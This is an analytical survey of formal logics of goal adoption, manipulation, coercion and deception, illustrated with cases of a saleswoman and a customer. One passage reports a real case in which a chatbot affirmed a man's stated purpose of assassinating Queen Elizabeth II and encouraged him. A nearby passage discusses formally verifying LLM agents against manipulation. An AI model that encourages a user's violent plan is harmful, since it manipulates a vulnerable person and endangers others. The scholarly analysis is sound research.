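- He can look for benevolence. Carol is benevolent towards John about a goal if, once she believes that he has it, she will come to have it too. She may be so because of who he is, because her job includes helping him, or because she owes him a favour.
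- He can offer an exchange. John knows ancient Greek, and Carol needs a translation.

These options have opposite requirements for what Carol knows. If John wants to exploit her, he would prefer that she not discover that he depends on her, because if she did, he would owe her something or look incompetent. If she doesn't plan to restart the server, he can still say he wants her to, as long as he gives another reason, which is that restarting it will serve one of her own goals and he mentions it only because he cares about her goals.

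If John wants Carol to help him out of benevolence, he has to do the reverse and make his need known to her, so he displays his helplessness and may exaggerate it. To make an exchange, he has to convince her that she needs him and that his help depends on hers. Restarting a server and translating Greek are unrelated until he connects them with a promise. Miceli and Cesta point out that a threat can create the same kind of artificial connection.

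The strategies closely match the sales cases. In case B, the saleswoman seeks the customer's benevolence by telling him about her quota. In case C, she creates a connection between a washing machine and a landlord. In case D, she is an exploiter who passes off her own interest as the customer's. He doesn't ask whose goal her advice serves because he believes she has adopted his goal of finding a suitable machine.

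Case A does not fit any of them. She reveals her interest, as someone seeking benevolence would, but gives him reasons unrelated to it. Castelfranchi's slides, which treat "influence/manipulation" as a single topic, would group her with the others because she also changes what he wants.

### Adoption as the best available goal

In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) describe goal adoption in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. They distinguish goals, which are states of affairs to bring about, from motivations, which are lasting drives that produce goals. For example, the motivation of greed might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

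Objects without motivations can take on goals in a limited sense. When Anne pours tea into a cup, the cup takes on her goal of storing the tea, and no persuasion is needed. Autonomous agents, however, have motivations and can refuse a goal. The specification gives each agent a function that scores how well a set of new goals would serve its motivations, given its existing goals. The agent adopts the goals another agent offers only if no other set of goals in its repertoire scores higher.

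Suppose that helping the saleswoman in case B is worth 4 to the customer and buying the rival machine is worth 3. He then adopts her goal. If the rival machine were worth 6, he would turn her down. In case C, she can overcome that preference by threatening him with a loss of 5, which reduces the value of buying the rival machine to 1. The rule compares only the totals, regardless of why one of them fell.

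Luck and d'Inverno say in their prose that an agent autonomously adopts only goals it has recognised in others, but their formal rule omits this condition. It refers to the adopter's motivations and the goals on offer, but not to the agent who offers them or to any belief about her. It is almost the same as their rule for generating an agent's own goals, which also selects the highest-scoring set. The customers in cases A and D satisfy the adoption rule as easily as the one in case B. Similarly, under the rule for giving up a goal, an agent drops an adopted goal when doing so best serves its motivations, whether or not the other agent still wants it.

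In one of their examples, Anne incapacitates Bill and lays him against the door to keep out the draught. An observer could say that Bill now has the goal of stopping the draught, as one might of a sandbag. But he has not adopted that goal, because Anne is using him without changing what he wants.

### Adoption with a belief about the other agent

Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001), in *Social Mental Shaping*, write the missing belief into the formula. Social mental shaping is their name for the effect of other agents, and of social roles, on an agent's beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. They list authority, a disposition to help, trust, persuasion and threats as its main modes, and they say that they are not trying to explain why or when it happens. For goals, and for two agents with no particular relationship, j is influenced towards p when there is another agent i such that:

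Gᵢp ∧ BⱼGᵢp ∧ (BⱼGᵢp ⊃ Gⱼp)

A target j takes on another agent's goal when the other agent has the goal, j believes that she has it, and if j believes this, then j has the goal too. The same formula works for beliefs, desires and intentions.

An agent can take on a goal from a role instead of from another agent. A new secretary may adopt the goal of carrying out the boss's wishes before anyone has been appointed boss. She must occupy the role of secretary and believe that the goal belongs to it. Panzarasa and colleagues also define influence within a relationship, such as boss and secretary, where both agents must hold linked roles and mutually believe that they do.

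The formula excludes case D, at least for the goal of buying the machine, because the customer doesn't believe that the saleswoman has that goal. But it cannot separate case A from case B. The sign ⊃ is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, so a statement of that form is true whenever its second half is true. In case A the customer knows that the saleswoman wants him to buy, and he does want to buy, so all the conditions hold even though her goal has no influence on his. Panzarasa and colleagues intend to cover people who already have a goal and gain a further reason for keeping it, but the formula cannot show that the further reason makes any difference. Castelfranchi's "relative to" is meant to supply the missing connection between the two agents' goals.

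The condition that the influencer share the attitude has a stranger result when the formula is applied to beliefs. A liar does not believe what she makes her listener believe, so her success does not count as influence, however completely he trusts her.

### Adoption through an exchange of proposals

*Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) builds on a model that psychiatrists developed for family therapy. Two agents each propose some options. From the first agent's point of view, every option belongs to one of four groups: those both agents proposed, those only the first proposed, those only the second proposed, and those neither proposed. A "relational style" specifies whether to keep or reject each group, which gives 2⁴ = 16 styles.

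In one example, Fred would like to watch a film or play cards, and Barney suggests a film or tea in the garden. If Fred keeps only the proposals they share, he will want to watch a film. If he replaces his proposals with Barney's, he will want a film or tea. If he rejects everything either of them mentioned, only going out is left. Experiments suggest that people use all sixteen styles, most often keeping their own proposals or accepting only the shared ones.

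The situation calculus, a logic of actions and the situations they lead to, turns this into a procedure:

1. Find the priority of Fred's original goal.
2. Drop that goal, unless his style merely keeps or narrows it.
3. Find the most specific of his broader goals that is compatible with Barney's proposal, such as doing some activity or other.
4. Adopt the combination that his style prescribes, as a way of achieving that broader goal and with the original priority.

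The exchange of proposals, together with Fred's style, triggers the change. Fred doesn't need to believe anything about why Barney wants tea. He actively pursues the new goal only if it is consistent with what he knows and with his more important goals, and he loses it if he drops the broader goal above it. If Barney stops wanting tea, nothing in the procedure makes Fred drop the goal. Fred ends up with a goal of his own that came from Barney, which is less than adoption in Castelfranchi's sense.

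Suppose the customer would take either washing machine and the saleswoman proposes this model. He ends up wanting it whether he accepts only what their proposals have in common or replaces his proposals with hers. The proposals are the same in cases A to D, so a given style of combining them produces the same goal in all four. An argument or a threat might affect which style he uses, but De Giacomo and Lespérance leave the choice of style, and the role of trust, to future work.

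### Knowledge and adoption in the five sales

A formal model that records both what the target knows and what he acts on can do better. The table covers only the saleswoman's goal that the customer buy this model.

| | He buys because she wants him to | He buys for reasons of his own |
|---|---|---|
| He knows that she wants him to | B, favour; C, threat | A, declared interest |
| He does not know that she wants him to | None | D, hidden commission; E, empty shelf |

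The bottom left cell is empty because nobody can act on a goal he has no idea of. Strictly, though, adopting a goal requires only belief, not knowledge. A customer who guesses correctly that the seller would like the sale, and buys to please her, would belong in that cell. If he guesses wrongly and she doesn't care which machine he takes, he is acting on a goal he has imagined.

Cases B and C are in the same cell, but only C involves a threatened loss. In case B, the target can refuse and be no worse off than if she had never spoken to him, apart from some embarrassment. In case C, he loses his landlord's goodwill and perhaps his flat if he refuses. The difference is one of degree when the person asking the favour has power over him. For example, an employee whose manager asks him to buy something may not be sure which case he is in.

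Case A is the only case in its cell, but a less honest version would fit there too. Suppose she declares her commission and then shows him only the running costs. He knows what she wants and buys for his own reasons, but those reasons are worse. The result doesn't show this difference, because the machine suits him in both versions. A model therefore has to record what evidence he had and whether she chose it to lead him to this machine.

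The quality of the customer's reasons also helps to separate case D from case E. In case E, he can see that the shop has one machine left. In case D, he has heard half the relevant facts from someone he wrongly takes to be neutral. But his reasons in case E would be just as good if she had emptied the shelf on purpose, and neither question in the table is about her intention.

The answers also depend on which of the saleswoman's goals the modeller asks about. Suppose she tells the customer in case D that she wants him to have this machine for his own good, as Miceli and Cesta's exploiter would. He then knows that she wants him to buy it, so his case becomes case A, but he still doesn't know that she wants to earn a commission. Similarly, the customer who buys to help her meet an invented quota knowingly adopts her goal of making the sale, but also serves another goal that she has hidden from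 him.

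## Manipulation as concealed use of another agent

Leturc and Bonnet define manipulation as deliberately instrumentalising another agent while making sure to conceal this from the victim. To instrumentalise someone is to get that person to act as a means to one's own end. Changing a person's beliefs is therefore manipulation only if it leads the person to act or refrain from acting.

The idea that manipulation is hidden comes from the social sciences. Leturc and Bonnet quote Robert Goodin, who says manipulation happens invisibly, and Sapir Handelman, who concludes that a target cannot identify the influence while it is happening. Goodin also requires that the victim act against his putative will, a condition that Leturc and Bonnet drop. Dropping it matters for case D (the hidden commission), where the customer wants a suitable machine and gets one.

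### Effects and deliberate effects

Their logic, KBE, has four operators for each agent.

| Formula | Meaning | True at world w when |
|---|---|---|
| Kᵢφ | i knows φ | φ is true at every world that i's knowledge leaves open at w |
| Bᵢφ | i believes φ | φ is true at every world that i's beliefs leave open at w |
| Eᵢφ | i's actions lead to φ, deliberately or not | φ is true at every world that i's actions leave open at w |
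| Eᵈᵢφ | φ is a deliberate effect of i | the set of worlds where φ is true is on i's list at w |

The first three operators work like those in earlier models. For the fourth, a proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true, and each agent has, at each world, a list of the propositions it deliberately brings about. Logicians call this list a neighbourhood. This is the usual way to interpret BIAT logics, in which side effects need not count as brought about.

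Leturc and Bonnet considered using Lorini and Sartor's deliberative STIT operator instead, but rejected it because of a case in which a driver crashes his car on purpose to claim the insurance and somebody on the road dies. His choice guaranteed the death, which would not have happened otherwise, so under the STIT operator he deliberatively saw to it, even though he did not deliberately kill anyone.

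An example with three worlds shows how a list avoids this result. In world x the driver crashes and somebody dies, in y he crashes and nobody dies, and in z he doesn't crash. Suppose x is the actual world and his actions leave only x open. Then the crash and the death are both effects of his actions. But his list contains only {x, y}, the set of worlds where the car is crashed. Somebody dies only in x, and {x} is not on the list, so the death is an effect but not a deliberate one.

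The example needs world y because without it the crash and the death would be true at exactly the same worlds, and the operator cannot distinguish such propositions. The modeller must also know what to put on the list. Ward and colleagues' test would use the driver's utilities to determine that he wanted the money and not the death, whereas KBE takes this as given.

Leturc and Bonnet's other objection to STIT concerns knowledge. Someone who leans on a door without noticing that it shuts can deliberatively see to its being shut, but people who do something deliberately know that they are doing it. KBE's main axioms for deliberate effects are:

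- Eᵈᵢφ ⇒ Eᵢφ. A deliberate effect is an effect. Since Eᵢφ implies φ, it has also come about.
- ¬Eᵈᵢ⊤, where ⊤ is any statement that is always true. Nobody deliberately brings about that two and two make four.
- Eᵈᵢφ ∧ Eᵈᵢψ ⇒ Eᵈᵢ(φ ∧ ψ). Two deliberate effects together are also a deliberate effect.
- Eᵈᵢφ ⇒ KᵢEᵈᵢφ and ¬Eᵈᵢφ ⇒ Kᵢ¬Eᵈᵢφ. Agents know what they are deliberately bringing about and what they are not.

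The converse of the third axiom, that a deliberate whole always has deliberate parts, does not hold. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and the nuts as separate projects. The converse would also make every consequence of a deliberate effect deliberate, including the trivial truths that the second axiom excludes.

For knowledge in general, KBE uses a weaker system called S4.2, in which agents know what they know but may not know what they don't know. *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), the journal version of the paper, explains that the logic should also fit human beings, who have this same limitation. Belief is linked to knowledge in the usual ways, so agents believe what they know and know what they do and don't believe. Leturc and Bonnet prove that the whole system is sound and complete,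 meaning that its axioms yield exactly the formulas true in every model of the kind described.

### Building the definition

Let i be the influencer, j the target and φ what j's action achieves. Instrumentalisation is then EᵈᵢEⱼφ: i deliberately brings it about that j's actions lead to φ. Concealment is Eᵈᵢ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ: i deliberately brings it about that j does not know this. Leturc and Bonnet place both under a single operator:

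Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ)

The formula Kᵢ¬KⱼIᵢq describes a saleswoman who knows that her customer is unaware of her intention. The outer operator adds the requirement that she deliberately produce or maintain his ignorance. It still follows that she knows he is unaware, because she knows what her deliberate effects are, and a deliberate effect has come about. A manipulator in KBE therefore always knows that the target does not know the manipulator's intention.

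In KBE, a saleswoman who hides her commission but wonders whether her customer has seen through her is not manipulating him, even if he suspects nothing. She does not know that he is ignorant, so she has not deliberately kept him ignorant. Failed attempts do not count as manipulation either. Other logics avoid this problem by separating intention from success. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes definitions of lying and deception that use one operator for intending φ and another for bringing φ about. With both operators, a modeller can write that she intends him not to know her aim but that he knows it anyway.

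Leturc and Bonnet's full definition adds a third item inside the brackets, a formula ψ, and requires only that the result be true for some ψ:

⋁_{ψ∈Σ} Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ ∧ ψ)

The finite set Σ contains the formulas that the agents can reason about. It includes ⊤, and setting ψ to ⊤ gives the shorter formula. The longer formula includes ψ because an agent can deliberately bring about two things together without deliberately bringing about each one. If the saleswoman deliberately brings it about that he buys in ignorance and pays in cash, the shorter formula might be false, but the manipulation can still be detected with the longer one by setting ψ to "he pays in cash". Leturc and Bonnet point out that a verdict of "no manipulation" therefore holds only relative to Σ, since the missing ψ could be something that nobody has considered.

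### Eight forms

The definition has variants along three lines. A constructive manipulation gets the victim to do something, and a destructive one prevents it. In a strong manipulation the victim's own act is deliberate, whereas in a soft one it need not be. And the manipulator may keep the victim from knowing about the influence or from believing in it. With ψ left out, the eight formulas are:

| | Hidden from knowledge | Hidden from belief |
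|---|---|---|
| Soft constructive | Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ) | Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬BⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ) |
| Strong constructive | Eᵈᵢ(Eᵈⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ) | Eᵈᵢ(Eᵈⱼφ ∧ ¬BⱼEᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ) |
| Soft destructive | Eᵈᵢ(¬Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢ¬Eⱼφ) | Eᵈᵢ(¬Eⱼφ ∧ ¬BⱼEᵈᵢ¬Eⱼφ) |
| Strong destructive | Eᵈᵢ(¬Eᵈⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢ¬Eᵈⱼφ) | Eᵈᵢ(¬Eᵈⱼφ ∧ ¬BⱼEᵈᵢ¬Eᵈⱼφ) |

Leturc and Bonnet's example of a soft constructive form is an advertiser who uses subliminal images. Someone who secretly steers voters towards an option uses a strong constructive form, because voters choose deliberately. Their destructive example is an eclipse attack on a computer network, in which a hacker cuts a machine off from all messages while it does not believe it is under attack. The saleswoman who hides the rival washing machine in the stockroom similarly prevents her customer from buying it without his knowledge.

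The labels "strong" and "soft" fit the destructive forms less well. A person who doesn't do something at all doesn't do it deliberately either, so ¬Eⱼφ implies ¬Eᵈⱼφ. "Strong" destructive manipulation therefore achieves less than the soft kind, because the victim may still do the thing by accident.

Requiring that the victim not believe he is being influenced is stricter than requiring that he not know it, because an agent believes whatever it knows. Suppose a customer correctly believes, on a mere hunch, that the saleswoman is steering him. He doesn't know it, so she has manipulated him only in the sense that concerns knowledge. A customer who wonders whether she is steering him and can't decide neither knows nor believes it, so he can be a victim of either kind of manipulation. Neither kind requires the victim to believe that no one is steering him.

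### The seller and the customer

Leturc and Bonnet illustrate the logic by modelling a seller on an e-commerce site. He tells a customer to trust him on the product's quality, claims that there is nothing better elsewhere, and adds that the customer is free to check for himself. This last remark can sway the customer without seeming to, since psychologists have found that telling people they are free to choose can strongly influence what they choose.

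The model has four worlds, with p for "the customer trusts the seller on quality" and q for "the customer buys".

| World | What happens | p | q | Worlds the customer considers possible | Sets on the seller's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | The seller builds trust to get him to buy | True | True | w, v | Every set that contains w, except the set of all four worlds |
| v | The customer trusts him and buys, without deliberate influence | True | True | w, v | {v}, {w,v} |
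| u | The customer buys without trusting him, and knows that the seller meant him to buy | False | True | u | {u}, {w,u,v} |
| a | The customer neither trusts him nor buys | False | False | a | {w,a} |

The seller always knows which world he is in. At w, v and u, the customer's own actions leave open just those three worlds. The check that w is a case of manipulation goes as follows:

1. The customer's actions lead to the purchase (Eⱼq) at w, v and u, which is the set {w,u,v}.
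2. That set is on the seller's list at w and at u, but not at v or a. So EᵈᵢEⱼq is true at w and u only.
3. The customer knows this only where it is true at every world he considers possible, which is the case at u alone. So ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼq is true at {w,v,a}.
4. The purchase and the ignorance occur together at {w,v}.
5. The set {w,v} is on the seller's list at w. So Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼq ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼq) is true at w.

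Leturc and Bonnet derive this result differently. They show that the seller deliberately gains the customer's trust, and that he deliberately ensures that if he gains it deliberately, he also deliberately gets the sale. He therefore deliberately gets the sale. Since {w,v,a} is also on his list, he deliberately keeps the customer from knowing this. Leturc and Bonnet then use the axiom about two deliberate effects to combine the two results.

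They classify the manipulation at w as soft and hidden from knowledge, but all four constructive forms are true there. The customer buys deliberately at w, v and u, so replacing Eⱼq with Eᵈⱼq changes no set in the calculation, and his knowledge and beliefs are identical in the model.

### Manipulation where nobody influences anyone

The formula is also true at v, because the set {w,v} is on the seller's list there too. Yet v is described as the world in which the seller does not deliberately influence the customer.

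The clause about ignorance causes part of the trouble. At v it is false that the seller deliberately makes the customer buy, and nobody can know something false, so the customer "does not know" it even though the seller has hidden nothing. The rest of the trouble comes from the list of worlds. The customer buys in ignorance at exactly the worlds where he trusts the seller, and at v the seller does deliberately gain his trust. The operator cannot separate two propositions that are true at the same worlds, as with the crash and the death when world y is missing.

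The full definition would still be true at v if the model included a customer who trusts the seller but doesn't buy, a world that Leturc and Bonnet leave out for readability. Adding that world would separate trust from the purchase, but the seller's list at v also contains {v}, and ψ may be any formula in Σ, including "the seller does not deliberately make him buy". World v is the only one where the customer buys, does not know of any deliberate influence and is not under any. The definition would therefore be satisfied with the absence of manipulation as one of its components.

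With the extra item ψ, the definition can count side effects as deliberate. If some deliberate effect in Σ is true only at worlds where the customer buys in ignorance, then adding the purchase and the ignorance to it does not change the set of worlds where it is true, so the definition counts the whole as deliberate. The simplest repair is to require EᵈᵢEⱼφ as a separate condition, which excludes v and keeps w. But this also excludes some of the cases for which Leturc and Bonnet introduced ψ, where getting the target to act is deliberate only as part of a larger whole.

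### Coercion without a threat

Cohen places manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Leturc and Bonnet want to show that their definition keeps it apart from its neighbours, so they give formulas for these as well. Their prose describes coercion as influence by means of pressure, without any dissimulation. With ψ again left out, the formula is:

Eᵈᵢ(Eᵈⱼφ ∧ KⱼEᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ)

Here i deliberately brings it about that j deliberately does φ and that j knows of i's deliberate influence. Leturc and Bonnet's armed robber fits this description. The formula is inconsistent with strong manipulation hidden from knowledge. If both were true, i's two deliberate effects would combine into one in which j both knows and does not know of the influence, and no one can bring about a contradiction.

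But the formula includes only half of the prose definition. It requires the influence to be open, but it doesn't require any pressure, threat or penalty for refusing. In the seller's model, the customer buys deliberately at w, v and u, and u is the only world where he knows that the seller deliberately brought this about. Both conditions therefore hold only in the set {u}, which is on the seller's list at u, and Leturc and Bonnet conclude that the seller coerced the customer in this world. Yet at u the customer just buys a product from a seller he doesn't trust, knowing that the seller wanted the sale. He may have bought it because he needed it.

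Case B, the favour, also fits the formula. The saleswoman deliberately gets her customer to buy the machine, and he buys it deliberately. By asking, she also makes sure he knows what she wants, since he cannot do her a favour without knowing that she wants one. She deliberately brings about both his purchase and his knowledge of her aim, and therefore their combination, so KBE classifies a granted request as coercion.

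Case A, the declared interest, has the same structure, because she tells him that she wants the sale before she persuades him to buy. Leturc and Bonnet say that an advertiser who doesn't hide the intention to sell is only influencing people. But by their formula, an advertiser who also labels the advertisement clearly, so that buyers know what it is meant to make them do, coerces everyone who buys because of it.

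A defender of the definition could use ψ to represent the pressure, but the definition requires only that some ψ make the formula true, and ⊤ always does. A defender could also argue that the saleswoman doesn't bring about a purchase that her customer was free to refuse. That would correct the result for case B but make the result for case D wrong, since he could also have kept his money there.

KBE cannot distinguish a free customer from a forced one. In STIT, one agent cannot guarantee another's deliberate act, because the act would then have no alternative. KBE has no order of events and no operator for what an agent could have done instead, so EᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ is consistent, and it is true whether j could have refused easily, only at a loss, or not at all. The formula for coercion describes open instrumentalisation, which includes threats.

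### Persuasion and deception

In KBE, i persuades j of φ when i deliberately makes j believe φ, written EᵈᵢBⱼφ, again with an optional ψ. The definition does not specify how the belief comes about, so a hypnotist who plants a belief and an accountant who shows someone the books both count as persuading. Cohen (2020) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that deception is more precisely defined as intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood than as intentionally causing a false belief, a distinction KBE cannot express.

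If ψ represents something hidden, Leturc and Bonnet speak of deception, and they define two types:

- Source concealment is Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢBⱼφ). The deceiver makes the target believe φ while hiding that it is doing so deliberately. Their example is a trader who spreads a rumour so that others will buy or sell shares.
- A credible lie is Bᵢ¬φ ∧ Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼBᵢ¬φ). The deceiver believes that φ is false, makes the target believe φ, and hides its own disbelief.

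Both therefore fall inside persuasion, as long as the hidden matter is among the formulas in Σ. Source concealment doesn't require φ to be false, so a trader who secretly spreads a true rumour is a deceiver. Since KBE has no operator for communication, a credible lie doesn't have to involve a statement. The saleswoman's pose as a neutral adviser in case D is a credible lie, although everything she says is true. The pose is also persuasion, and if it helps to sell the machine while hiding that she is steering the buyer towards it, it is part of a manipulation. The formulas for manipulation, persuasion and deception differ, but a single sale can satisfy all of them.

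KBE handles unintended false beliefs better. In Cohen's example, Paul manipulates Mary and thereby leads her to form false beliefs he did not intend. Cohen counts this as manipulation without deception. In KBE, her beliefs are effects of Paul's actions but not deliberate ones, so EᵢBⱼφ is true and EᵈᵢBⱼφ is false.

Leturc and Bonnet also derive the legal principle that whoever acts through another acts himself. If i deliberately brings it about that j brings about φ, then φ is also an effect of i's actions. They infer that a manipulator shares responsibility for a crime that the manipulated agent commits. The proof does not assume concealment, so the result also holds for someone who openly asks a friend to commit the crime.

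### What would separate the open cases

To tell cases A, B and C apart, a logic has to represent why the customer buys.

| Case | Why he buys | What the model would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A, declared interest | The figures favour this machine | His beliefs about the machines, and whether his choice depends on them |
| B, favour | She wants the sale | A goal of his that depends on his belief about her goal |
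| C, threat | She will ring his landlord if he refuses | What refusing would cost him, and that she would impose this cost because he refused |

Adding a symbol for "bad for j" to KBE would not be enough for case C. The obvious formula is Kⱼ(¬Eᵈⱼq ⇒ badⱼ), "he knows that if he doesn't deliberately buy, it will be bad for him". Because KBE's "if … then" is true whenever its first half is false, this formula is true of any customer who knows he is deliberately buying, whether or not he was threatened.

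The 2021 logic that Leturc and Bonnet developed with Lorini and Sartor avoids this problem. It labels histories as good or bad and represents what an agent knows before deciding. For each action the agent can choose, this knowledge must leave open at least one history in which he chooses it. "He knows that refusing is bad for him" is therefore a claim about histories in which he refuses, and is not vacuously true.

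A warning would still satisfy it, for instance if the saleswoman truthfully told him his old machine was about to flood the kitchen. A description of a threat must add that she will ring the landlord if he refuses but not if he buys. The 2021 language can express this because it names actions and puts them in order, though Bonnet and colleagues do not define coercion.

Representing goal adoption would require more changes to the logic. In the 2021 logic, each agent has one thing it likes and one it dislikes, and no action changes either, so the customer in case B cannot adopt the saleswoman's goal. To represent this adoption, a logic needs an operator for goals and a way to make one agent's goal depend on a belief about another agent's goal, as in Castelfranchi's definition. With these additions, one could keep Leturc and Bonnet's coercion formula as a general definition of open instrumentalisation,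 and treat requests, arguments and threats as different ways of doing it.

### The journal version

The 2022 article defines manipulation as a deliberate effect of one agent to instrumentalise another while making sure to conceal "that effect". In the 2020 paper, the manipulator concealed the instrumentalisation instead. The new wording is closer to the formula, in which the target doesn't know of the influencer's deliberate effect. Leturc and Bonnet keep the same rules of inference, and the logic still centres on the deliberate-effect operator.

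*Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* claims, in the abstract of the author's version, that manipulation differs from coercion, persuasion and deception. The definitions do differ, but that does not make the definition of coercion a good one. The verdict about world u rests on a calculation repeated in the notes to the article, in which the seller deliberately gets the customer to buy deliberately at w and u, and the customer knows this only at u. The definition therefore still appears to count a customer who merely sees what the seller wants as a victim of coercion.

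Both versions treat concealment as a lack of knowledge or belief. In 2020, Leturc and Bonnet deferred the case of a victim who has never thought of the possibility.

### Hiding a link between arguments

In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) study manipulation in conversation. They treat it as intentionally influencing an agent's beliefs in a predictable direction, with or without falsehoods. Unlike Leturc and Bonnet, they do not require the victim to act.

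The model is a network of arguments that can support or attack one another. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. Each agent also has beliefs about the arguments and the links between them. If an agent believes an argument, believes that it supports a second one, and sees nothing that attacks the second, the agent will believe the second at the next step. Attacks work the same way in reverse. Beliefs that nothing affects stay as they are.

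Manipulation then has three conditions:

- Belief change. The strength of an argument, as the target sees it, crosses a threshold.
- Intention. The influencer believes that the target will hold the belief at the next step.
- Concealment. A chain of at least two links, each of which the target believes in, connects the influencer's argument to the conclusion, but the target believes in no direct link between them.

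On the accompanying conference poster, *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction* (2025), Brännström and colleagues call these conditions necessary and sufficient. Honesty is a separate matter. An agent is truthful if it believes what it asserts, lies if it disbelieves it, and bluffs if it neither believes nor disbelieves it.

Brännström and colleagues take their example from a real case, in which a court sentenced a man to nine years for an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II that a chatbot had encouraged. He told the chatbot that he thought the assassination was his purpose, and it called that very wise. He asked why, and it answered that he was very well trained. In their reconstruction, the strength that the man gives to his purpose starts at 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3, and rises to 0.8 once he accepts the remark about wisdom. His question weakens that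 remark and lowers the strength to 0.4, and the chatbot's answer restores it to 0.8. The answer supports the remark only indirectly, by attacking the question that had attacked it, and the model counts this indirect support as concealed.

The account's advantage over KBE is that it follows a belief as it rises and falls over several steps, and the record of those steps explains why a conversation counts as manipulative. But the transcript contains only the arguments, so the modellers have to infer the beliefs, including the chatbot's supposed disbelief in its own remark.

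The condition for intention is also weak, because it requires only a prediction. A doctor might tell a patient the truth about his diagnosis and foresee that he will conclude he is going to die. By this test, she intends that conclusion even if she hopes to prevent it. Leturc and Bonnet introduced their operator to exclude such foreseen side effects.

The greater difficulty is what the definition counts as concealment. Suppose the saleswoman in case A has declared her commission and says that this machine suits her customer. He objects that it breaks down more often than the other. She replies, truthfully, that he does so little washing that the saving outweighs the repairs, and he is convinced. Her reply attacks his objection, which attacked her claim. He believes that both of these links exist, but he doesn't believe that her reply is directly linked to her claim, so under the definition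 she has concealed something. She also expected to convince him, and she did. All three conditions therefore hold, and the definition classifies an honest answer to an objection as manipulation.

In case D, she tells him about the low running costs, and he takes this directly as a reason to buy. Nothing counts as concealed under the definition, because there is no chain of two links. Brännström and colleagues also mention withholding an argument as a possible strategy, which would cover the repair records she leaves out. But her commission is in the model only if the modeller makes it one of the arguments.

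Two of the three researchers have since proposed this kind of checking for agents built on large language models. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) argue in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* that such checking is the way to limit the harm these agents may do when they behave erratically. But a checker that used the 2025 definition of concealment unchanged could flag a sales agent for answering an objection honestly, and pass one that never mentioned who was paying it.

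## Not knowing and never having considered

In case D, the hidden commission, the customer doesn't know that the saleswoman is steering him. That could be true of three quite different people:

- A wary customer wonders whether she has a stake in the sale and can't tell.
- A trusting customer has considered that she might have one and decided that she doesn't.
- An unsuspecting customer has never thought that a shop assistant might care which machine he buys.

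The customer in case D as first described is the trusting one. He is convinced that the advice he has had is impartial, which requires some idea of what partial advice would be. The unsuspecting customer takes her advice much as he takes the price on the label, without considering whether it is partial. The wary customer can ask about repairs, and the trusting one can change his mind if he sees her commission slip. The unsuspecting customer might see the same slip and not connect it with her advice.

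### Why KBE has no place for the unsuspecting customer

Let m stand for "the saleswoman deliberately gets the customer to buy", which is written EᵈᵢEⱼq in Leturc and Bonnet's logic KBE. A trusting customer believes that m is false (Bⱼ¬m). A wary customer believes neither m nor its negation (¬Bⱼm ∧ ¬Bⱼ¬m). An unsuspecting customer, who has never considered m, also has neither belief, so the same formula describes him.

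KBE also has the axiom ¬Bⱼm ⇒ Kⱼ¬Bⱼm, so a customer who doesn't believe that she is steering him knows that he doesn't believe it, even if he has never considered the question.

Knowledge in KBE is weaker than belief in this respect, since agents may fail to know what they don't know. One might hope to fit the unsuspecting customer in there, as someone who doesn't know m and doesn't know that he doesn't. But the axioms rule this out:

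1. Agents believe what they know, so whoever doesn't believe m doesn't know m.
2. Agents know what follows from what they know. A customer who knows that he doesn't believe m therefore also knows that he doesn't know m.
3. By the axiom above, every customer who doesn't believe m is in that position.

In KBE, therefore, only people who believe m are ignorant of their own ignorance about m. An example is a customer who is certain, without good grounds, that she is steering him, which makes him nearly the opposite of the unsuspecting customer.

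Leturc and Bonnet left awareness to future work, but they point out that their finite set Σ works like a list of what an agent is aware of, except that every agent has the same list in every world. In their e-commerce example, Σ includes the formula for "the seller deliberately gets the customer to buy", so the customer can already reason about what the seller is hiding from him.

### Awareness as a separate ingredient

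Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which one must be aware of a concept before one can have beliefs about it. In the version that Schipper (2014) sets out in *Awareness*, a survey of the field, each agent has at each world a list of formulas. This list is independent of the worlds that the agent considers possible. There are three operators:

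| Formula | Meaning | True at world w when |
|---|---|---|
| Lⱼφ | j implicitly knows φ | φ is true at every world j considers possible at w |
| Aⱼφ | j is aware of φ | φ is on j's list at w |
| Kⱼφ | j explicitly knows φ | both conditions hold |

Implicit knowledge is what the earlier models called knowledge. From here on, K stands for explicit knowledge, except where KBE is under discussion.

The unsuspecting customer's list contains neither m nor any formula containing m, so he doesn't explicitly know m, and he doesn't explicitly know that he doesn't know it. The wary customer's list includes these formulas. In the standard version of the model, an agent who is aware of φ and doesn't know φ knows that he doesn't know it, so the wary customer, unlike the unsuspecting one, knows that he doesn't know m.

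The idea of implicit knowledge can also describe the customers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, who knew about sales tactics but were too busy to apply what they knew. They had the knowledge implicitly but were not aware of the tactics at that moment. Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret when the agent lacks the concept altogether, as if Newton claimed to know the theory of relativity but regretted not being aware of it. This objection is weaker for the busy customers, who had the concept and needed only a reminder.

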